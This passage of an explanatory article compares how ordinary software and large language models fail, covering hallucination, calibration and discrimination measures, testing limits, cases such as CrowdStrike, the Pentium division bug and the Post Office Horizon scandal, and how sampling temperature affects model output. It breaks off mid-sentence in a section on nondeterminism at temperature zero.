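# How ordinary software and language models fail, and why users may not know when a model is wrong

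## What do "deterministic", "correct" and "reliable" mean for software and for language models?

Ordinary software and large language models both give wrong answers, but they tend to fail in different ways. A conventional program follows instructions that a programmer wrote. It usually gives the same output for the same input, and it often reports an error when it cannot complete a task. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, builds its answer piece by piece using probabilities learned from a very large body of text. Its wrong answers usually have the same form and tone as its right ones. Most of the terms engineers used to describe failure long before language models existed also apply to these models, though words such as "reliable" now need more care.

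If a user asks a database for the birthday of a person who has no record in it, the database returns zero rows. A language model may give a wrong date instead. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available language model, for the day and month of Adam Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew it. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

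Whether either output counts as a failure depends on the specification, which states what output a system should give for each input. The database's specification is to return every stored row that matches the name. If no row matches, the empty result is correct, even though the user doesn't get a birthday. The prompt to DeepSeek-V3 also amounts to a specification. A correct output would be the true date or, failing that, some indication that the model has no date to give, and all three answers violate this specification.

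Someone who asks a language model a question may have no way to check whether the answer is correct. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) separates a description of what a task should accomplish from a description of how to verify the result. The equation x³ − x = 0 supplies both, since anyone can check a solution by substituting it back in. "What is the longest river in the world?" is a clear question, but someone who needs to ask it probably cannot tell that "Mississippi" is wrong. Software testers call any means of deciding whether an output is correct a test oracle, and someone asking for a person's birthday usually has none. Many requests to language models are vaguer. Stoica and colleagues point out that "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?" could refer to Venice in California and Paris in Texas, and that nobody can fully specify a good poem about a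 white horse in Shakespeare's style. "Correct" has no definite meaning for such a poem, so the comparison with software is clearest for requests that have a right answer.

A system is deterministic if it gives the same output every time for the same input and the same starting state, whether or not that output is right. A deterministic database can return nothing for a query one day and a date the next if a clerk added the record overnight, because its starting state has changed. An output is correct if it agrees with the specification. Reliability is the probability that a system does what it should, under stated conditions and over a stated period or number of uses. If a system handles each request correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it has only about a 37% chance of handling a hundred requests without an error.

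Failures also differ in whether the system signals them. In a signalled failure, the system indicates the problem, for example through an error message, an empty result or a crash. In a silent failure, it delivers a wrong result as if it were right. The user who wanted a birthday from the database could see that they hadn't got one, whereas the three dates from DeepSeek-V3 were silent failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a standard 2004 reference by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, attributes the signal to mechanisms inside a system that check the service it delivers. These mechanisms can also go wrong, by raising a false alarm or failing to raise one when needed. (The paper uses "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all, so the term may have a different meaning in older literature.) An empty result is also an imperfect signal, because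 a misspelled name returns zero rows too.

Each wrong date was a plausible error, a wrong answer that a reader without independent knowledge could easily take for a right one. Each was also a hallucination, the usual name for a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Copying "3 July" into a form would be overreliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. If the model had answered "I don't know", that would have been an abstention, and it would have served the user about as well as the empty result.

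### How the properties come apart

A billing program that should add 20% tax but uses a rate of 19% will return 119 for a price of 100 every time. It is deterministic, yet wrong on every taxable sale. This consistency helps the people who maintain the program, since anyone who notices the error can reproduce it, but running it again won't reveal the error to someone who doesn't know the correct rate.

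If the programmer followed the written requirements but the requirements were wrong, the program is correct against its specification and still charges customers the wrong amount. Avižienis and colleagues also count this as a failure, because they define failure by what the system is for, which a written specification may describe badly. They add that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences.

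A program can use randomness and still be reliable. Cryptographic software commonly looks for prime numbers with the Miller–Rabin test, which draws random numbers as it runs, so two runs on the same input can in principle disagree. A prime always passes, while a composite number passes any one round with a probability of at most 1/4. The probability that it passes twenty independent rounds is at most 1/4²⁰, less than one in a trillion. This bound holds for every composite number. A language model's score of 90% on a test gives no such assurance for each question, because the score is an average over questions, and the model may get a particular question wrong on nearly every run.

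A specification can also be precise without requiring fixed outputs. Stoica and colleagues give the example of a waiting line in which customers arrive at random at an average rate λ and a single clerk can serve them at an average rate μ. The average time a customer spends in the system, including service, should be 1/(μ − λ). If eight customers arrive per hour and the clerk can serve ten, the average is half an hour. One customer's time can't show whether a simulation of this line is correct, but an engineer can run the simulation many times and test statistically whether the average matches the formula.

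Repeatability and correctness come apart in measurements of AI systems too. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied agents, language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. They ran each task five times and scored the consistency of outcomes as

$$(2p-1)^2,$$

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds on all five runs scores 1. So does an agent that fails on all five. One that succeeds on three of the five scores 0.04. The billing program would do very well on this measure.

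Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" more broadly than the engineering probability, to cover consistency, robustness to changed wording or faulty tools, predictability of failure, and the severity of harm when something goes wrong. They argue that an average success rate hides all of these, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, adopts the same headings. The broader usage makes practical sense, but it can mislead. A model can score high on consistency and still have a low chance of giving a right answer, so calling a model "reliable" means little unless the reader knows which quantity was measured.

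### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, units of text that are a word or part of a word. For a given prompt it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The surrounding software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, and so on until it picks a token that marks the end. A setting known as temperature controls how often it picks tokens other than the one the model rates most probable. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the formula for any length. For an answer of three tokens it comes to

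$$P(abc \mid q) = P(a \mid q) \times P(b \mid q, a) \times P(c \mid q, a, b),$$

with q for the prompt and a, b and c for the three tokens in order. Each probability depends on the prompt and on the tokens already picked.

Suppose that after the birthday prompt the model assigns a probability of 0.05 to the token "03", then 0.99 to the hyphen, then 0.12 to "07". Ignoring the end marker, the answer "03-07" has a probability of 0.05 × 0.99 × 0.12, or about 0.6%. The user would see the same five characters if the probability were 99%.

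This procedure has no counterpart to zero rows. A search of a table can find nothing, but the probabilities of the next token always add up to one, so there is always a token to pick. "I don't know" is a possible output, yet for the procedure it is one more string of tokens, and it appears only if it gets enough probability in competition with the dates. (The way developers train and grade models tends to favour the dates.)

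The probabilities come from training. In its first stage, pretraining, developers adjust the model until its probabilities fit a huge collection of text as closely as they can. This goal is a kind of specification, and developers can measure how well a model meets it, but it concerns which text is likely to follow which. If many documents repeat a mistake, a model that fits them well gives the mistake a high probability. If the documents never mention a certain person's birthday, a well-fitted model still puts most of its probability on dates after the words "was born on", because dates usually follow those words. Kalai and colleagues note that each person has 364 false birthday claims for every true one, all equally well formed. Always picking the most probable token would not prevent such errors, because the most probable of the 365 dates may have a probability of only 1%.

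Kalai and colleagues reject the explanation that language models make errors because they produce one word at a time, as autocomplete does. Human speakers also produce one word at a time, and the paper's mathematical argument applies to any model fitted to the distribution of a language, however it produces its output. They acknowledge that a model could avoid false statements by always outputting "I don't know", but it would fail badly at the task that pretraining measures. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) includes the simpler observation that a model that gives every string of text some probability, as language models commonly do, will sometimes produce a false one. This alone shows very little, since "sometimes" could mean once in a billion answers.

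A language model's answer to a factual question can be correct or incorrect in the ordinary sense, depending on the question and the facts. However, the basic procedure for generating text has no step that checks the answer against them. Developers can add one, such as a database search.

### Calibration and discrimination

A numerical confidence score might show whether an answer is right if its wording does not. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe several ways to get one: computing it from the token probabilities, which chat users normally never see; asking the model to write a percentage; or inferring it from hedges and refusals in the text. These signals may disagree, so a study should state which it used.

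Confidence scores are calibrated if they match the share of answers that are right, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The statistician Philip Dawid introduced the idea in 1982 with the example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days for which the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Discrimination is how well confidence scores, whether a model's or a person's, rank right answers above wrong ones, and it depends only on the order of the scores.

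The table below shows ten invented answers, seven right and three wrong, with scores from three imaginary models. The "flat" model gives every answer 70%, an example that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also use. The "graded" model gives each answer either 100% or 40%. The "inflated" model never gives an answer less than 95%.

| Answer | Outcome | Flat | Graded | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 70% | 100% | 99% |
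| 2 | right | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| 3 | right | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| 4 | right | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| 5 | right | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| 6 | right | 70% | 40% | 99% |
| 7 | right | 70% | 40% | 99% |
| 8 | wrong | 70% | 40% | 95% |
| 9 | wrong | 70% | 40% | 95% |
| 10 | wrong | 70% | 40% | 95% |
| **Calibration error** | | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| **AUC** | | 0.50 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into M groups, or bins, by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

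$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here N is the number of answers, |B_m| is the number in bin m, acc is the share of that bin's answers that are right, and conf is their average confidence. An error of zero is perfect. The flat model has an error of zero because its answers all fall in one bin, with 70% right at 70% confidence. The graded model also has an error of zero, because all five of its answers at 100% confidence are right and two of its five at 40% are right. For the inflated model, with 99% and 95% in separate bins, the error is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.95, or about 0.29. With bins ten percentage points wide, all ten answers fall into one bin and the error becomes 0.278. This is a small example of the dependence on binning that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn about.

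For discrimination researchers use the area under the curve, written AUC or AUROC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{+}N_{-}} \sum_{i=1}^{N_{+}} \sum_{j=1}^{N_{-}} \Bigl[\mathbf{1}(c_i > c_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(c_i = c_j)\Bigr]$$

N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, c_i is the confidence of a right answer, and c_j is the confidence of a wrong one. **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, print the formula without the term for ties. Without it, the flat model would score 0.

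The table contains 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. All 21 pairs are ties for the flat model, so its AUC is 0.5. It is perfectly calibrated but cannot discriminate between right and wrong answers. The graded model ranks 15 pairs correctly and ties on 6, so its AUC is 18/21, counting each tie as half. The inflated model ranks every pair correctly, so its AUC is 1.

These differences matter to someone who has time to check only some of the answers. The flat model's user learns that about three in ten are wrong but not which ones. With the graded model, checking the five answers at 40% turns up every error. With the inflated model, checking the three answers at 95% would be enough if the user had discovered that answers at 95% tend to be wrong. A user who takes the percentages at face value will accept all ten answers. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence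 and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both calibration and discrimination. Lower scores are better. The flat model scores 0.21, the graded model 0.12 and the inflated model 0.27.

*CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence in models that reason before they answer, cautions that a model can look well calibrated by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Something close to this happened in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026), which tested Jais, an Arabic-oriented model with seven billion parameters, on 4,927 Arabic medical exam questions. Jais had an average confidence of about 62% but got only 30.8% of the questions right, compared with 24% expected from random guessing. Mariya then applied a standard correction, dividing the model's scores by one fitted number, and the calibration error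 dropped from 0.31 to 0.04. The AUC was 0.58, and the correction could not have raised it, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order. After the correction, Jais's confidence was about 30% on nearly every question, which was close to its average accuracy.

Qwen2.5, another seven-billion-parameter model in the same study, ended with a slightly worse calibration error on English questions, 0.07, but its AUC of 0.73 was high enough to be useful. Its error rate was 43.9% over all the questions and 9.8% over the fifth on which it was most confident. Both models are small by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest systems. The gap between the two measures persists in larger models, though. Among the 15 models that Rabanser and colleagues tested, released up to mid-2026, the newer ones were noticeably better calibrated. On GAIA, a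 set of general assistant tasks, their discrimination had not clearly improved, and in some of the most recent it had got worse.

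## How dependable is ordinary software, and how do users find out that it has failed?

Ordinary software rarely comes with a confidence score. A spreadsheet shows a total without one, and most people accept the total. They have good reason to, but more because programmers have ways to find and fix mistakes than because programs are free of them.

Once an accountant has compared an invoice with the written specification and noticed that the billing program charges 19% tax instead of 20%, a programmer can reproduce the mistake, trace the calculation to the line that contains 0.19, and correct the number. Every customer then gets the right total from the next release on. The programmer also adds a test, called a regression test, which checks that entering 100 gives 120. This test usually runs automatically with all the older ones whenever anyone changes the program, so the same mistake can't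 easily return.

Many programs also check what people type in. A flight booking form rejects 31 February, and if the program can't reach its database, it shows an error message instead of a list of flights. People who have seen hundreds of such messages may come to assume that a program has worked if it shows no error, and they may then assume the same of chatbots.

These safeguards catch only the errors that somebody anticipated. A form that rejects 31 February will still accept 3 July from someone born on 13 July. The regression test works because somebody knew the correct total was 120. Testers call a known correct answer like this a test oracle.

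### From fault to failure

Engineers distinguish a mistake in a program from its effects, and Avižienis and colleagues use three terms to do so. A fault is the cause of an error, such as the 0.19 in the billing program. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as a tax amount of 19 in memory. A failure occurs when the service that users receive departs from the correct one, as when the program issues an invoice for 119.

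A fault doesn't always produce an error. As long as the company sells only untaxed goods, the program never uses the line with 0.19, and the fault stays dormant. An error doesn't always produce a failure either. On a sale of two pence, the program calculates a tax of 0.38 pence instead of 0.40, but both round to zero, so the invoice is right. A program can therefore serve most people well for years and still contain many faults.

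The chain can also continue into other systems. If the billing program sends wrong totals to an accounting program, that failure becomes an external fault for the accounting program, which adds the totals correctly but produces a wrong tax return. The person who notices the problem may be using a program several steps removed from the one with the faulty line of code.

A check inside the program can catch an error before the user gets a wrong result. Suppose the billing program compares the tax on each invoice with the official rate before printing it, and stops if the amounts don't match. The error is then detected, and the user sees a signalled failure. Without the check, the error is latent and the failure is silent. Some engineers design systems that, to an acceptable extent, fail only by stopping, which is inconvenient but which users won't mistake for a right answer. Avižienis and colleagues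 call these fail-halt or fail-stop systems.

Some faults are harder to reproduce than the wrong tax rate. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault "solid" if engineers can reliably trigger it and "elusive" if they can't. An elusive fault might make a program lose a change only when two clerks save the same record within a few thousandths of a second of each other. Avižienis and colleagues argue that most of the faults left in large, complex software are elusive, because these faults depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. This is plausible, since testing tends to remove the solid faults first. It also means that bugs in mature software tend to be harder to reproduce than bugs in new software.

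### How much testing can show

Suppose a company runs its program n times without a failure and wants to know how high the failure rate could still be. If the program fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

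The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 3,000 failure-free runs, the bound is 0.1%. A program that fails at least 0.1% of the time has at most about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. A single failure among the 3,000 raises the bound to roughly 0.16%. Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on the scale of use. At that failure rate, a payment system that handles a million transactions a day would get about a thousand wrong every day.

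The bound holds only if the test runs resemble real use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* argues that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it defines failure, states the operating conditions and has documented evidence, and that the evidence stops being valid when those conditions materially change. The same applies to the billing program. If nobody tested sales to foreign customers, the 3,000 runs are no evidence that it handles them correctly. After a rewrite of the tax calculation, the count starts again from zero. The testers must also recognise wrong results, or 3,000 incorrect invoices for 119 will count as clean runs.

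The most demanding uses would require more test runs than anyone could carry out. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Software that keeps an aircraft in the air might have to fail no more than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. To support that claim with the 95% bound, the software would have to run for three billion hours without a failure. Even a thousand machines running side by side would need more than three centuries to do this.

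Butler and Finelli also considered ways around this. They concluded that statistical models that extrapolate from how quickly testers find and fix faults also need far too much testing. Another approach is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the result that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 runs, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail on the same run only about three times in 100 million. However, separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem, and experiments had cast doubt on whether such versions fail independently. Showing that they do at very low failure rates would take as much testing as the method was supposed to save.

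This argument covers only what statistics from test runs can establish, so it doesn't imply that aircraft software is unsafe. Engineers also have other kinds of evidence, including design reviews and, for some programs, mathematical proof that the code meets its specification for every permitted input. But a proof can't show that the specification is right or that the processor will carry out the code as written.

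### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its Falcon program. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were still widespread because many of these computers belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

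CrowdStrike's own analysis, published in August 2024, traces how the fault led to the failure. Falcon looks for signs of an attack by comparing activity on the computer with rules that CrowdStrike sends out. In February 2024 the company introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months, because every rule in use accepted anything in the 21st field, so Falcon never looked for a value there. One of the new rules of 19 July required Falcon to check that field, so it tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20 and read memory beyond the end of the list. Because the part of Falcon that did this runs at the core of Windows, the error stopped the whole computer.

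CrowdStrike had tested the new type of rule, and a separate program checked each update before release. But the tests had used rules that accepted anything in the last field, and the checking program was written on the mistaken assumption that Falcon would supply all 21 values. Several months of successful updates were therefore not representative of the one that failed.

Anyone could see that something was wrong, because the computers showed a blue error screen and many crashed again each time they started. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Repairing the machines took much longer, because technicians often had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete a file by hand. About ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that roughly 99% of its Windows installations were running again. A signalled failure can do enormous damage, so Avižienis and colleagues grade the severity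 of a failure separately from whether the system signals it. But the signal allowed repairs to start early, because within hours everyone affected knew that their computers had failed and CrowdStrike knew why.

### Processors that calculate wrongly

A correct program can give wrong answers if the processor running it is faulty. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College, noticed that some of his calculations with prime numbers came out wrong on a computer with Intel's new Pentium processor. He spent months ruling out his own program and other parts of the computer as the cause before he told Intel in October that the chip divided some numbers incorrectly.

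The Pentium worked out quotients a little at a time, using a table built into the chip. Five entries in the table were missing, but only a few divisions needed them. The best-known example is 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727, which is about 1.33382. The Pentium gave 1.33374. It gave this wrong quotient every time, in the same form as a right one and with no error message.

Intel had already found the fault but had not announced it. The company calculated that a division of two random numbers would go wrong about once in nine billion times, and that a typical spreadsheet user would get a wrong result once every 27,000 years. At that rate, a tester would need about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of hitting the fault. IBM, which sold computers with the chip, disagreed. It assumed many more divisions a day and argued that the numbers people actually type into spreadsheets trigger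 the fault more often than random ones do. On its assumptions, a user might get a wrong result every 24 days. Most of the gap between the two estimates came from different assumptions about typical use.

In December 1994 Intel offered to replace the chip for any owner who asked, and set aside $475 million for the costs. Programmers also worked around the fault. Their software checked whether the divisor had one of the risky patterns and, if so, multiplied both numbers by 15/16 before dividing. This left the quotient the same but kept the chip from using the missing entries. Because the fault was solid, the same remedy worked on every Pentium.

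A modern processor contains several cores, each of which can run a program. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported that some cores in the company's data centres miscalculated, although neighbouring cores of the same design did not. They put the number at a few per several thousand machines. Most of these cores miscalculated only occasionally, at a rate that could depend on temperature, voltage or clock speed, and some started to fail only after working normally for a time.

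One processor core made consistent mistakes when it encrypted data, and matching mistakes when it decrypted them. A program that encrypted and decrypted a file on this core would have recovered the original and detected no error, but decrypting the file on any other core produced gibberish. In another case, a damaged database index gave wrong answers to some queries, depending on which copy of the database handled them. The same code with the same input could give different outputs on two supposedly identical processors, which contradicts a basic assumption about deterministic programs.

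These faults are also difficult to trace. When Google's engineers suspected a particular core, further testing confirmed the suspicion only about half the time. In the other cases, either the core was not faulty or nobody could reproduce the failure. These figures come from one company with an unusually large number of machines. The owner of a single laptop is unlikely to have a faulty core, but some wrong results are to be expected in a data centre because it has so many cores.

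### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The UK Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon in 1999. Sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, used it to record their sales and cash. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often demanded the missing money from the sub-postmaster, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. English courts convicted hundreds of people on the evidence of Horizon's figures.

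Some of the money that Horizon showed as missing had never existed. In 2015, a sub-postmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, entered a cash transfer of £8,000. The screen didn't change when she pressed the key to confirm, so she pressed it again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. The three extra transfers left her accounts £24,000 short. The screen showed this figure like any other balance, with no sign that a fault had produced it.

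Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, and add that people may accept it without thinking, or even unwillingly because they have no alternative. The sub-postmasters had to use Horizon and had no means of examining it. Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal?* argues that they therefore could not rebut the legal presumption that computers work correctly. The defence needed evidence of a malfunction to do so, and the effects of Horizon's faults were not visible from a branch. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser, ruling on a civil case brought by a large group of sub-postmasters, concluded that faults in Horizon could have caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts.

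The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes how the presumption came about. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a document produced by a computer was admissible only if the computer's user could show that there were no reasonable grounds to think the document inaccurate because of improper use, and that the computer had been working properly or that any malfunction had not affected the document. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal the section without replacing it. Since 2000 the courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a defendant shows that it may not have been, the party relying on the evidence must prove that it was.

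The Law Commission had reasoned that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by someone entering wrong data. In the terms used here, it assumed that most software failures are signalled. *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, in Solicitors Journal, argues that the presumption rests on incorrect conclusions by the Commission, and Horizon is strong evidence for that view. The article also mentions a later fault in the courts' own computer system that caused evidence to disappear or appear lost.

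Section 69 might not have protected the sub-postmasters. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working properly. A Post Office employee who had seen no error messages could have said the same about Horizon in good faith. The presumption was also not the only cause of the convictions. Computer Weekly blames the employees and lawyers who controlled the prosecutions, and reports that employees signed statements of truth that were untrue. An honest prosecutor who knew of Horizon's faults would have had to disclose them, even though the presumption allowed a court to assume that the system was working.

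Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice took evidence from January to April 2025, and in September 2026 it was still promising on its page to summarise the responses "in due course". So much evidence now comes from computers that restoring section 69 as it stood might apply it to every text message and email in a trial. The ministry therefore proposed to cover only evidence that software generates, including output from AI, and to leave out material that a device merely records. This boundary is awkward because the ministry put breathalyser readings outside it, even though a breathalyser also uses software to turn a measurement into a number.

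In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill in the House of Lords that would have restored section 69. She argued that the presumption in effect reverses the burden of proof in some criminal cases (*Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026, Parallel Parliament's copy of the official record). She withdrew the proposal and made a milder one in March. It would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

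Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters for years, supported her with comparisons that the minister had sent him. According to his summary, quoted on Parallel Parliament, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory procedure for authentication. He remarked that criminal justice in these countries had not come to a halt. This suggests that a stricter rule could be workable, although such a brief summary doesn't show how often courts there examine the software. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, asked how a defendant could contest a computer's output without access to the system that produced it.

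Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too, because the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. As Arbuthnot pointed out in Parallel Parliament's account, this left the presumption in place. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included an item on computer evidence under Part 20 of the Rules, which deals with hearsay. It concerned ways to encourage compliance with the existing statutory conditions for admitting evidence, a much smaller step than abolishing the presumption. The committee made *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* in June, and most of them came into force on 5 October. They amend nothing between Part 18 and Part 24, so Part 20 is unchanged. As of early October 2026, seven years after Fraser's judgment, the presumption therefore appears to stand.

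Courts are also still dealing with cases about Capture, software that some branches ran from floppy disks on single computers before Horizon. In March 2026 the first of fewer than 30 such cases was on its way to the Court of Appeal, and Lord Beamish, another campaigner for the sub-postmasters, told the Lords that the Post Office was opposing it.

### What can be done about a silent failure

The Pentium, Google's faulty cores and Horizon all failed silently, so users of ordinary software can't rely on an error message to alert them to a failure. They usually learn of it from something outside the calculation, such as a second result that disagrees or cash that doesn't match the accounts.

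Engineers can find such disagreements sooner by doing the same work twice and comparing the results. Avižienis and colleagues explain that identical copies can catch hardware faults that strike each copy independently, but that catching reproducible faults in a shared design requires copies with separate designs. Two Pentiums would have returned the same wrong quotient, but a Pentium and an older Intel chip disagreed. Another core of the same model is enough to expose one of Google's bad cores. Hochschild and colleagues estimated that simple detection would take about twice the computing work, and automatic correction perhaps three times, because with only two results a program can't tell which one is wrong.

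Comparing records often takes less work than repeating a task. Accountants have long checked one set of books against another, and comparing the sum that left one branch with the sum that reached the other would have exposed the duplicated transfers at Dalmellington. Programmers can also build in checks that signal failures that would otherwise be silent. After July 2024, CrowdStrike made Falcon check the number of values and began releasing such updates in stages, so that a bad one would reach fewer computers before someone noticed.

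An advantage of software is that once someone has found a fault, they can often also correct the mistakes it has already caused. A company that discovers the 0.19 in its billing program can search its records for every taxable sale, recalculate the tax and send each customer a corrected invoice. The company doesn't have to judge the old invoices one by one, because the fault affected them all in the same way. This works less well for an elusive fault, which may have damaged only a few records and left no trace of which ones.

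All these remedies depend on somebody suspecting a failure and having the access to investigate it. Nicely could run his calculation on another computer, and Google's engineers could take a suspect core out of service and test it. The sub-postmasters suspected Horizon, but Fujitsu, which built and ran it, held the records of its known faults. Those records became public only through a High Court case with about 550 claimants, twenty years after the prosecutions began.

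## How repeatable is a language model's output, and would repeatability make it right?

The billing program that charges 19% tax gives the same wrong total every time. A chatbot may give different answers to the same question. Developers can remove much of this randomness, but a model that always gives the same answer to a question can still be wrong every time.

### Sampling and temperature

Most of the variation comes from sampling, the step in which software picks the next token according to the model's probabilities. The model first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The scores can be positive or negative, and they don't add up to anything in particular. The software then divides them by the temperature and converts them into probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, give the formula:

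$$P_T(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here z_i is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between the scaled scores, which gives the top-scoring token more of the probability, while raising it spreads the probability more evenly across the tokens.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and only two tokens have any real chance of coming next. "Sydney" has a score of 1.2 and "Canberra", the right answer, has a score of 1.0. At a temperature of one, e^1.2 is about 3.32 and e^1.0 is about 2.72, so "Sydney" has a probability of 3.32/(3.32 + 2.72), or 0.55. "Canberra" has the remaining 0.45. The same two scores give different probabilities at other temperatures:

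| Temperature | "Sydney" (wrong) | "Canberra" (right) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 2 | 52% | 48% |

At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so software usually just picks the top-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding. Here that token is "Sydney", so the model is wrong every time, whereas at a temperature of one it is right 45% of the time. No setting makes "Canberra" more likely than "Sydney", because dividing both scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

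If the two scores were swapped, the model would be right every time at a temperature of zero and wrong 45% of the time at a temperature of one. Lowering the temperature therefore helps on questions where the model's top answer is right and hurts on the others. On a test where the top answer is usually right, a low temperature may well raise the average score, but the model will consistently get the remaining questions wrong.

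Sampling matters more when the model acts on its choice, because the temperature setting can then change what happens to a customer rather than just the wording of an essay. Hydari and Iqbal use the example of a customer-support agent that must choose its next step after a refund request. They give the options invented scores of 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for passing the case to a human, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. The agent denies the request about 0.1% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, about 2% at a temperature of 1 and about 8% at a temperature of 2.

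Developers could avoid this by always using greedy decoding, but the resulting text can become repetitive. Some users also want variety. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a brainstorming tool offering the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be poorly suited to its purpose.

Two other common settings exclude unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example, a top-p setting of 0.9 keeps both cities, but a setting of 0.5 keeps only "Sydney", because its probability of 0.55 is above 0.5. Both settings help prevent strange, improbable choices, but they don't correct the model when its most probable answer is wrong.

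Sampling can be repeatable too. The software draws its random numbers from a formula that produces the same series whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Suppose the software picks "Sydney" if a draw between 0 and 1 is below 0.55, and "Canberra" otherwise. As long as the probabilities stay the same, a seed that produces 0.3 gives "Sydney" on every run, and one that produces 0.7 gives "Canberra". Fixing the seed makes the answer repeatable but no more likely to be right.

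### Why the same prompt can give different text at temperature zero

In principle, greedy decoding should always produce the same text from the same prompt, but in practice it often doesn't. In September 2025, Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which explains why. The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store most of the numbers in a language model with a limited number of digits. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because the computer rounds after each addition, the order of the additions can change the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all very close to the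 true sum of zero.

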